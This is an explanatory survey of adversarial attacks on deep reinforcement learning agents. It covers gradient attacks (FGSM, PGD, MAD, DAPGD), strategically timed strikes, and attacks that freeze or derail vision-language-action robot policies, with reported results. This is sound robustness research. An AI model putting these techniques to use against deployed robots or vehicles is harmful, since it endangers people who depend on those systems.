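# Adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, and training agents to withstand bounded input changes

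## What is being attacked, and what may the attacker change?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and Go, control robots and drive vehicles. As with other neural networks, a change to the input that a person would not notice can completely change the output. In an adversarial attack, the attacker deliberately searches for such a change. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, attacked an agent that had a perfect score at the video game Pong. They changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, and the agent lost every point.

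### How an agent acts and learns

At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation of that state, such as a screen image or a set of joint angles. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the state from the observation because an agent in the real world seldom observes everything. Many papers use one symbol for both, but the distinction matters under attack because an attacker can falsify the observation without changing the state.

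The policy, written π, is the rule that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights so that the agent earns a high return, the total reward of an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Training usually works with a discounted return:

r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. Published scores are more often plain sums, as in Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, the first study of this kind of attack on finished agents.

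The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The difference between two Q-values therefore measures how much a mistake reduces the expected return. If the best action in some state has a Q-value of 10 and another has a Q-value of 4, taking the worse one once lowers the expected return by 6.

Four training methods come up often. The deep Q-network (DQN), which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced, estimates the Q-value of every available action and picks the action with the highest. The other three methods train a network that outputs action probabilities, and they raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) runs several learners in parallel and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each state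 is. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how much the action probabilities can change in one update. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) pursues a similar aim more simply, by no longer rewarding a change in an action's probability once the change passes a threshold. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the network typically outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the agent draws its action from that curve.

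### The two test beds

Nearly all the numerical results in this field come from two families of simulated tasks. One is a set of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts how DQN learned many of these games from only the pixels and the score, using the same network design and training procedure for each. In Pong, the agent moves a paddle and tries to get a ball past its opponent. The *Pong* page in the Farama Foundation's documentation for the standard software lists six joystick actions and a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels. Researchers usually shrink the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and feed the network the last four frames, which makes 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. The return in Pong is points won minus points lost, and ranges from -21 to +21. Other games have different scales. The undefended DQN agents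 that Zhang and colleagues trained earned 34 in Freeway and about 1,300 in BankHeist.

The second family runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its robots include Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, and the agent receives a short list of positions and velocities instead of an image. Hopper is a single leg with a torso. According to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, the agent reads 11 numbers and sets three torques. At each step it earns 1 point for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight simulated seconds, and ends early if the torso drops too low or leans more than about 11 degrees.

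Under these rules, a Hopper robot that stands still for a whole episode earns a return of about 1,000. One that earns 3,000 over the full 1,000 steps has moved forward at about two metres per second. A return well below 1,000 means the robot fell early or went backwards.

The test beds also differ in how a small input disturbance changes the agent's actions. For a DQN agent, the disturbance has no effect unless it changes which action ranks highest, in which case the agent makes a different joystick move. On a MuJoCo robot, it usually shifts each torque slightly.

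### The threat model

Huang and colleagues describe the threat that most later work has adopted. The attack takes place after training, when the network's weights are fixed, and alters observations between the sensor and the policy. At each step, the environment in state s produces an observation o, the attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the policy chooses an action based on o + δ. The environment then moves on from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from satellite positioning. A false reading does not move the car, but the car may steer into a wall because it acts as if it were somewhere else. They formalize this arrangement as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

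An observation perturbation therefore affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision, as Schott and colleagues point out. A policy that takes the same action either way performs just as well. Zhang and colleagues also treat the attacker as a stand-in for the worst error a sensor could make, so the subject is of some interest even where nobody has a motive to tamper.

The problem would be trivial if an attacker could replace the observation with anything, so researchers limit the size of the perturbation. They measure size with a norm, which converts the changes to an observation's values, such as 0.3, -0.4 and 0, into a single number.

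- The l_1 norm adds up the absolute changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The l_2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 0.09 + 0.16 + 0, which is 0.5.
- The l_infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest norm a perturbation may have, and the set of all observations within that budget is called a ball. Under l_infinity the ball is a box, because the attacker may move every input by up to epsilon at once. Under l_1 the budget limits the total change across all inputs, and the attacker can concentrate that change in a few of them. To compare the norms, Huang and colleagues set each attacker's budget to the norm of a perturbation that changes every input by epsilon. For an Atari agent with epsilon at 0.001, the l_1 budget is then about 28, enough to turn 28 pixel values from black to white, while the l_infinity attacker must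 keep every pixel within 0.001 of its original value.

Most work on defences uses l_infinity. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) still does, with the customary budgets. The table gives some of these budgets, along with the returns that Zhang and colleagues measured for undefended agents (DQN for Pong and PPO for the robots). The input and action counts for Walker2d come from *Admissable* (2026), a study of missing sensor data, and those for Humanoid come from the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page.

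| Task | Numbers in the input | Actions | Return without attack | Usual l_infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28,224 | 6 joystick actions | 21 | 1/255 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 torques | 3,168 | 0.075 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 torques | 4,620 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 348 (376 in older versions) | 17 torques | 5,271 | 0.075 |

A budget of 1/255 is one step on the 256-level grey scale of an ordinary image file. The robot budgets are harder to picture because Zhang and colleagues apply them to normalised inputs, meaning that the software first rescales each position and velocity to a comparable spread. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) instead sets its limits in the sensors' raw units, so its epsilon is not the same quantity as that of Zhang and colleagues. Using a single epsilon for every input is a simplification,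 since some sensors are more reliable than others. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) replaces it with a separate limit for each input that can vary with the state.

The threat model also includes what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's network weights and can calculate how changes to the input affect the output. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must use something else, such as a substitute network trained on the same task or recordings of the task done properly.

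The other is the period that the budget covers. A per-step budget renews itself: the attacker may use up to epsilon at every step, whatever happened before. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead fix a total B for the whole episode:

√(‖δ_0‖² + ‖δ_1‖² + ‖δ_2‖² + …) ≤ B

where ‖δ_t‖ is the l_2 norm of the perturbation at step t. With B = 1 and 100 steps, the attacker can make a change of size 0.1 at every step or a single change of size 1. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also considers an l_1 total, which simply adds up the changes over the episode. A total of 1 spread evenly over 100 steps then allows only 0.01 at each. A guarantee for one type of budget therefore does not translate directly into a guarantee for another, even when the numbers look alike.

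Several other attacks on reinforcement learning fall outside this threat model, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many of them. Poisoning corrupts the data or rewards during training, so that the agent learns a bad policy. An attack on actions alters the command after the policy has issued it, for example by adding a small error to a car's steering angle. An attack on the physics changes physical properties of the environment, such as a robot's mass or the friction of the floor, while the agent still observes the true state. An opponent in a shared game, often called an adversarial policy, can also defeat the agent through its own moves, even though the agent's observations are all accurate.

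### Why a sequence of decisions differs from a single classification

Attacks of this kind began with image classifiers, where a wrong label on one image has no effect on the next. An agent's mistakes, however, affect what it observes later. If an attacker causes Hopper to apply a bad torque, the torso tilts, and the next observation shows a posture from which it is harder to recover, even if the attacker doesn't alter that observation. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes perturbations as compounding along the agent's path for this reason. An agent that falls at step 200 loses all the reward it would have earned in the remaining 800 steps.

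The natural measure of an attack is therefore how much it reduces the agent's return, and the number of actions it changes can be a poor guide. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Pong, where the agent's moves matter much more when the ball is close and approaching than when it is far away or retreating. An attacker could corrupt many moves while the ball is far away or retreating without reducing the agent's return. Wu and colleagues note that the harm from a single perturbation may also take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate.

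Experimenters estimate the return under attack by averaging over episodes. Huang and colleagues used ten episodes for each result, Zhang and colleagues used 50, and Andam and colleagues used 1,000 for each attack. These averages cover only the attacks that were tried, and a better attacker might push the return lower. Apart from sampling error, they are therefore upper bounds on the agent's return under the strongest possible attack.

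An attacker can also choose when to perturb an agent's input, a choice that doesn't exist when the target is a classifier labeling a single image. Kumar and colleagues assume an adversary that sees the earlier states, observations and actions, adapts to them, and saves its budget for the steps where a mistake does the most harm. In Hopper it has up to 1,000 steps to choose from, and it can see the result of each perturbation before choosing the next.

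## How does a tiny change in the input make the agent choose a bad action?

Even an attacker who may change each of an Atari agent's 28,224 inputs by at most 0.001 can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how to choose those directions for image classifiers. The method needs only a small adjustment to work on agents.

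### One step along the gradient

Suppose first that a score depends on the inputs in a purely linear way:

g(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

Let the score be the best action's lead, meaning the amount by which its Q-value exceeds that of the runner-up. A perturbation δ changes the lead by w_1 δ_1 + w_2 δ_2 + … + w_n δ_n. Under an l_infinity budget the attacker can treat each term separately. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds epsilon wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative:

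δ = ε · sign(w)

To lower the score, the attacker reverses every sign. Either way, the score moves by ε · m · n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.001, the Atari agent's score can move by 0.001 × 0.01 × 28,224 inputs, or about 0.28. If the agent's preferred action led by less than that, the agent picks a different one. With the same m and ε but only Hopper's 11 inputs, the score could move by 0.00011.

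Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because most of the changes it causes cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves by 0.001 in a random direction, the typical shift is 0.001 × 0.01 × √28,224, or about 0.0017, and the attacker's shift is 168 times as large.

A neural network is not linear, but the attacker can treat it as if it were over a short distance. The gradient takes the place of the weights: it lists how fast the output changes as each input changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust a network's weights during training, can also calculate this gradient. The attacker picks a loss J, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse, and computes

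δ = ε · sign(∇_x J)

where ∇_x J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient calculation per observation.

For a classifier, J measures the error against the correct label. An agent has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained agent's preferred action is the right one. Their loss is the negative logarithm of that action's probability, so raising the loss makes the action less likely.

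DQN needs one more step. A minute change to a pixel almost never alters which action has the highest Q-value, so the gradient of the agent's choice is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)) / [exp(Q(a_1)) + exp(Q(a_2)) + …]

For example, Q-values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 become probabilities of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. These probabilities vary smoothly with the pixels, so the attacker can follow their gradient. Only the attacker uses the probabilities, and the agent chooses its actions as before.

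Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this. A ReLU-type network is made up of many linear pieces, and the paper reports that an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different pieces. The network was also less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The linear argument gives a good way to construct an attack, but it does not fully explain why the attack works.

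### The first results on trained agents

Huang and colleagues attacked agents in four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). For each combination of game and training method (DQN, TRPO or A3C), they trained five policies and kept up to three that scored close to the best. Every combination was vulnerable. In many cases, FGSM with an l_infinity budget of 0.001 cut the return by half or more.

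A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image, too small for any viewer to see. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would round the change away, so the attacker has to alter the numbers after the software has read the image.

They also adapted FGSM to the other two norms. Under l_2, the perturbation is the gradient itself, rescaled to the permitted length. Under l_1, the attacker concentrates the whole permitted change in the pixels with the largest gradients. In one Pong frame, the l_1 attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. For the same epsilon, l_1 attacks reduced returns the most, although a viewer could spot the altered pixels.

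DQN agents were more vulnerable than agents trained with other methods, especially to l_infinity attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The comparison included few agents, since some combinations of game and method produced only one policy good enough to test. Perturbations computed on a different network trained for the same game also lowered returns, though by less.

### Several steps, and a better target

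FGSM measures the gradient once and then moves the full distance, even if the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and measures the gradient again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

x_(k+1) = Π[x_k + α · sign(∇_x J(x_k))]

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any input that has left the budget back to its edge. Suppose a pixel started at 0.500 and the budget is 0.004. If a step takes the pixel to 0.505, the projection returns it to 0.504. FGSM is the special case of a single step of length epsilon.

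PGD can get stuck at a perturbation that no small step improves, so attackers often run it from several random starting points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of five images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. But their evidence is about the loss on a single image. For an agent, the perturbation that makes it least likely to choose its current best action may not be the one that most reduces the return.

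Even so, PGD sharply lowers the returns of undefended Atari agents. When Zhang and colleagues ran ten steps with a budget of 1/255 on each frame, the DQN agent's return fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from about 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

The harm an attack does also depends on its loss function. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that making the best action less likely does not necessarily make the worst action more likely. With the Q-values of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5 above, an attack that only stops the agent from choosing the best action may leave it with the second best, whose Q-value is just 0.2 lower, while the worst action's is 1.5 lower. They therefore used the agent's Q-values to identify the worst action and followed the gradient that raised its probability. However, if only small input changes are allowed,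 this attack may be unable to force the worst action even when forcing the second best is possible.

### Attacking continuous actions

A MuJoCo robot has no list of actions to rank. The attacker must decide which way to push its torques, and one way is to use a critic that estimates the Q-value of any action. In a critic attack, the attacker searches for the perturbation that minimises

Q(s, π(s + δ))

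The policy chooses an action based on the false observation s + δ, and the critic rates that action in the true state s. The attacker uses the gradient of this rating to adjust δ over several steps.

Zhang and colleagues found an error in how Pattanaik and colleagues set up this calculation. The earlier version gave the false observation to the critic too, so it minimised Q(s + δ, π(s + δ)). An attacker can lower this value by finding an observation that looks like a bad situation, whether or not the resulting action is harmful. In Hopper, for example, the attacker might choose an observation in which the torso seems about to fall, even if the policy responds with a torque that suits the robot's real posture. The corrected version was more successful in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

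A critic attack still needs a good critic. PPO usually learns only V(s), the value of a state, and V(s) does not rate individual actions. Searching for an observation with a low V repeats the same error.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no critic, the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. It looks for the observation within the budget that changes the policy's action probabilities the most. For a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width, this means maximising

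(μ(s) − μ(s + δ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(s + δ))

where μ is the centre of the curve and Σ describes its width in each direction. If the torques vary independently, the formula divides each torque's shift by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. A shift of 0.2 counts as 4 for a torque with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.16 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient is zero at the true observation, where the difference is at its minimum, so the search adds random noise to its steps to get going.

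The table gives the average returns of undefended PPO agents in their tests, with the budgets from the previous section.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | Critic attack | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 |

MAD cut Humanoid's return by more than three quarters but hardly affected Walker2d's. It searches for a different action, which is not always a worse one. The Walker2d agent was still not robust, because Robust Sarsa, an attack that trains its own critic, cut the same agent's return to 914. The critic attack barely lowered Walker2d's return and did not lower Humanoid's at all, perhaps because of the problem with V.

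A more recent attack also targets the whole bell curve. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, noted that ordinary PGD on a continuous policy often compares single actions drawn at random, which makes its gradient noisy. Their distribution-aware attack, DAPGD, instead maximises the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap:

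−ln ∫ √(π(a | s + δ) · π(a | s)) da

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The tests used TRPO agents driving a simulated car, with a budget of 0.1 and up to 100 steps.

| Task | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Best earlier attack (TPGD) | DAPGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.5 |
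| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that, on average across three tasks, DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67% more than the best earlier attack. Most of that advantage comes from the Button task, where the reduction was about 45% larger, compared with less than 7% larger on the other two.

They did not compare DAPGD with MAD, although the two attacks are similar. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, the Bhattacharyya distance is d²/(8σ²), while the divergence that MAD maximises is d²/(2σ²). The first is a quarter of the second, so their gradients have the same signs. If both attacks use signed steps, they can differ only when the observation also affects the standard deviation.

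### Is the network fragile, or the policy?

All these attacks exploit a network's gradients, but a better network would not necessarily solve the problem, because an agent without a network can also be vulnerable. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves around a small grid, earning +1 at a target and −1 whenever it enters a trap. The agent stores its policy in a table with one entry per cell, and an exact algorithm finds the best action for each.

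Without an attack, the agent walks to the target. The attacker may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, which is enough to send the agent into a trap repeatedly. Every entry in the table is correct, but the right move in one cell can be disastrous in a neighbouring cell. The game ends only at the target, so the undiscounted losses can add up without limit. A policy that also used the agent's past observations and actions did better against the same attacker.

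The 2020 paper on SA-MDPs gives an even smaller example, with three states. The policy that is optimal without an attack earns no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns some.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that in complex tasks the best action stays the same for every input change within the budget, except in a nearly negligible share of states. An agent that followed the optimal policy would then also be robust, without giving up any natural return.

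Li and colleagues blame the way networks are trained. DQN training reduces the Bellman error, the gap between a Q-value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Standard methods effectively keep this error small on average, so a network can still be badly wrong on the few unusual inputs an attacker looks for. The researchers conclude that training should reduce the largest error instead.

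The disagreement is about whether the allowed change can make one situation look like another that calls for a different action. In the grid it can, by design. In Pong, a change of 1/255 per pixel cannot move the ball's image to another part of the screen, so the best move stays the same and the network must be at fault. Zhang and colleagues (2021) likewise consider the network the likely main weakness in Atari games. The cause is less clear for robots, because a false joint-angle reading may be accurate for a slightly different posture, and when the robot is close to falling, the two postures may need different torques.

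### World models and large robot policies

Most of the agents above use small networks that map an observation straight to an action, but newer designs are also vulnerable. One family learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. Agents of the Dreamer type compress each camera image into an internal state, combine it with a memory of earlier images, and learn to act partly from predicted future steps.

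*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks, half of them robot manipulation and half continuous control. The agents were attacked with FGSM and ten-step PGD, using five losses. Two losses target the policy, one by changing its action probabilities and the other by making them more random. A third lowers the critic's estimate of the state's value. Of the remaining two, one disturbs the agent's internal state and the other makes that state inconsistent with the world model's prediction.

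The robustness score averages performance over a range of budgets, with a maximum of 1. On the manipulation tasks, the standard Dreamer agent scored 0.92 under random noise but 0.55 under the attack on the model's predictions. On the control tasks, the scores were 0.80 and 0.40. That attack was among the weaker ones, doing the most damage in only 4 of the 80 pairings of agent and task. Lowering the value estimate did the most damage in 32 pairings, and making the actions more random did the most in 28. However, the budgets included 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these is about ten times the usual Atari budget.

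The value attack's success is surprising because it uses a kind of loss that Zhang and colleagues criticised in 2020. The loss pushes the critic to assign a low value to the false observation, but doesn't account for which action the agent will take. A likely explanation is that a Dreamer agent's policy and critic use the same internal state, so an image change that misleads the critic can also mislead the policy. The agent's memory can then carry the error into later steps.

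Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are larger still. They build on models pretrained on images and text and turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. Most learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards, but they act in the same kind of loop, and the same gradient attacks work on them.

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked three VLA policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT goes directly from image to action, DeepThinkVLA first writes a plan in words, and RD-VLA refines an internal state over 12 passes. The table shows the percentage of tasks each policy completed. The FGSM and PGD budgets were 8/255, and the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.2.

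| Policy | No attack | Random noise | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.5 | 89.0 | 83.5 | 18.2 |
| DeepThinkVLA | 93.0 | 92.7 | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| RD-VLA | 89.2 | 14.8 | 65.2 | 0.0 |

RD-VLA's FGSM result comes from perturbations computed on DeepThinkVLA, so it understates what a direct attack could do. The other two rows show that a weak attack can be misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT looks much more robust than DeepThinkVLA under FGSM but less robust under PGD. OpenVLA-OFT also performs well under random noise with a standard deviation more than six times the PGD budget.

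Smaller budgets can be enough to make an agent fail. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that agents' success rates were near zero on some groups of LIBERO tasks after six attack steps with a budget of 4/255.

An attacker can also make a robot stop. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for images that make a VLA policy output its "do nothing" or end-of-action signal whatever the instruction. Their method alternates between replacing words in a set of instructions with synonyms that make freezing less likely and adjusting the image until the policy freezes on those instructions too. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0. PGD against a single instruction succeeded 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Freezing also helps the attack last,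 because the camera view stays the same while the robot is still.

These VLA results come from simulated tasks or images, and Trinh and colleagues caution that success with PGD does not show that a perturbation would still work in the physical world. The evidence from real robots comes from larger, visible changes. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers placed a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, in view of the camera above a robot arm running OpenVLA. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. A patch can change its part of the image by any amount, so it is not limited to the small l_infinity budgets of the other attacks.

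## Can an attacker succeed by striking at only a few moments, or steer the agent to a chosen end?

Most of the attacks in the previous section alter every observation, and most aim only to lower the return. An attacker may prefer to alter fewer observations, since each alteration takes computation and raises the risk of detection. An attacker may also want a specific outcome, such as making a car hit a certain obstacle. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) proposed an attack for each purpose.

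### The timing problem

Lin and colleagues give the attacker a switch for every time step. The switch b_t is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation at step t and 0 if not, so the agent sees

s_t + b_t δ_t

The attacker chooses the switches and the perturbations to make the agent's expected return as low as possible, subject to

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L ≤ Γ

where L is the length of the episode and Γ is a cap much smaller than L.

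There are 2^L ways to set the switches, so the exact problem grows exponentially with episode length. For a Hopper episode of 1,000 steps, that number has 302 digits. Even an attacker who strikes exactly three times has about 166 million sets of moments to choose from, and must also find a perturbation for each strike. A recording of a normal episode is of limited help, because a strike at step 50 changes what happens at every later step. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the exact problem with two simpler ones, deciding when to strike and choosing what perturbation to use.

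### Striking when the agent has a strong preference

Their timing rule, the strategically-timed attack, uses the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max_a π(a | s) − min_a π(a | s)

The attacker strikes whenever c(s) reaches a threshold β, so a lower β means more strikes. For a DQN agent, the attacker first turns the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function.

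Suppose a Pong agent can move its paddle up, leave it where it is or move it down, and assigns these (invented) probabilities:

| Position of the ball | Up | Stay | Down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the paddle | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Near the paddle | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

With β at 0.5, the attacker does nothing while the ball is far away. When the ball is near, the attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the agent move down, its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues searched with the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen output. They stopped the search once no pixel had changed by more than 0.007, just under two grey levels. In the Pong episode they illustrate, a strike at step 84 changed the agent's action from up to down, and the agent missed the ball. A strike at step 25, when the ball was far away,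 did the agent no harm.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Qbert and Chopper Command). On average, striking at 25% of the time steps lowered the return as much as striking at all of them. DQN agents were more vulnerable in most of the games, though not in Pong. Since A3C usually scores higher, they suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. However, in *Minimalistic Attacks*, Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that on Space Invaders an agent trained with a relative of A3C scored higher than a DQN agent without an attack, but lost its score faster under attack.

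### Thresholds on value and on entropy

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, tested several schedules for perturbing frames on an A3C agent playing Pong, using FGSM with a budget of 0.001. Perturbing only every tenth frame did little damage. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. Reuse takes less computation but still alters every frame.

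Their timed attack strikes only when the critic's estimate of the current state's value exceeds 1.4, on the reasoning that the agent is then close to scoring. It struck about 120 times per episode, almost the same as the 125 strikes from attacking every tenth frame, but did far more damage.

However, the attacks in that comparison differ both in how they choose when to strike and in how closely the strikes are grouped. The critic's estimate usually changes gradually, so the strikes it triggers probably come in runs of neighbouring frames, while the fixed schedule spaces them out. In Pong, an agent can often correct a single wrong move on the next frame, so some of the advantage may come from striking several times in a row. A comparison with runs of strikes placed at random would have separated the two effects.

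Qu and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probabilities. For m actions, their formula is

H(s) = −[p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + … + p_m ln p_m] / ln m

The result is 1 when all actions are equally likely and approaches 0 as the agent becomes certain of one action. In the Pong example, it is 0.998 when the ball is far away and 0.34 when the ball is near. The attacker strikes when the entropy is below a threshold.

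This attacker could see the agent's action probabilities but not its weights, and could change only a few pixels per frame. A genetic algorithm chose the pixels and their new values by repeatedly combining and slightly altering the best candidates so far. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, changing one pixel in an average of six frames per episode cut a DQN agent's return from 224 to 13.7. Episodes averaged 535 frames, so the attacker altered about 1% of frames. An agent trained with PPO also lost much of its return, after 27 altered frames.

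Such a low number is possible because the attacker could change the chosen pixel by any amount, even from black to white, and because a single miss in Breakout does heavy damage. The usual l_infinity budgets don't allow such large changes to a pixel. In Breakout, the player has five lives and loses one whenever the ball gets past the paddle, so six strikes are about one per life.

### Is a confident agent at a critical moment?

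The probability gap and the entropy both measure how strongly the agent prefers an action. The attacker cares more about how much a mistake would reduce the agent's expected return, which is the difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions. An agent can strongly prefer one action even when the choice barely affects its return. If one action has a Q-value of 5.01 and the only other has 5.00, the optimal policy always takes the first, so the probability gap is 1, its maximum, although a mistake would reduce the expected return by only 0.01.

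Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in the driving simulator TORCS. The strategically-timed attack tended to strike on a straight stretch, from steps 65 to 95. The agent was earning a lot of reward there and strongly preferred one steering angle, but a steering error was not very dangerous. The danger came at a corner, from steps 105 to 135, where the car was unstable.

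Thresholds that suit the Pong example could also miss a critical moment. For example, a car may be approaching an obstacle that it can pass equally well on the left or the right. The agent gives each of those actions a probability of 0.5 and driving straight ahead 0. The gap is only 0.5 and the entropy is 0.63, so the attacker could fail to strike at the one moment when a forced error would cause a crash.

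With DQN, the attacker can use Q-values, which directly estimate how much reward a mistake would lose, but the softmax function distorts them. With two actions, a Q-value lead of 0.1 becomes a probability gap of 0.05, a lead of 5 becomes 0.987 and a lead of 50 becomes 1.000. The last two gaps are almost the same, although one mistake loses ten times as much reward as the other. Using the raw difference in Q-values would avoid this. A value threshold has a different weakness, because the value can be high even when the next action doesn't matter. A Pong agent that has just hit a shot its opponent can't reach is in a valuable state, but its next few moves make no difference.

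Results from whole games are mixed. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the strategically-timed attack with strikes distributed uniformly over the episode. Their score is the average of two numbers:

- the share of strikes that change the agent's action, minus the share of time steps with a strike;
- how far the return falls, as a fraction of the distance from the game's highest possible return to its lowest.

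With all three methods of computing the perturbations (FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner), the strategically-timed attack scored higher than the uniform strikes in Pong, Seaquest and Boxing, but lower in Ms. Pac-Man and Fishing Derby. With PGD the shortfalls were small, at 0.65 against 0.67 and 0.66 against 0.70, and each result averages only three tests. The shortfall was larger with Carlini–Wagner in Ms. Pac-Man, at 0.40 against 0.56.

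A strong preference can also make a strike more likely to fail. If the agent prefers its best action by a wide margin, the attacker needs a larger perturbation to change its choice, and the budget may not allow one. Suppose a mistake in one state would reduce the agent's total reward by 6 but the strike works only 10% of the time, while a mistake in another state would reduce it by 1 and the strike works 90% of the time. The expected damage is 0.6 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, so the attacker should choose the second.

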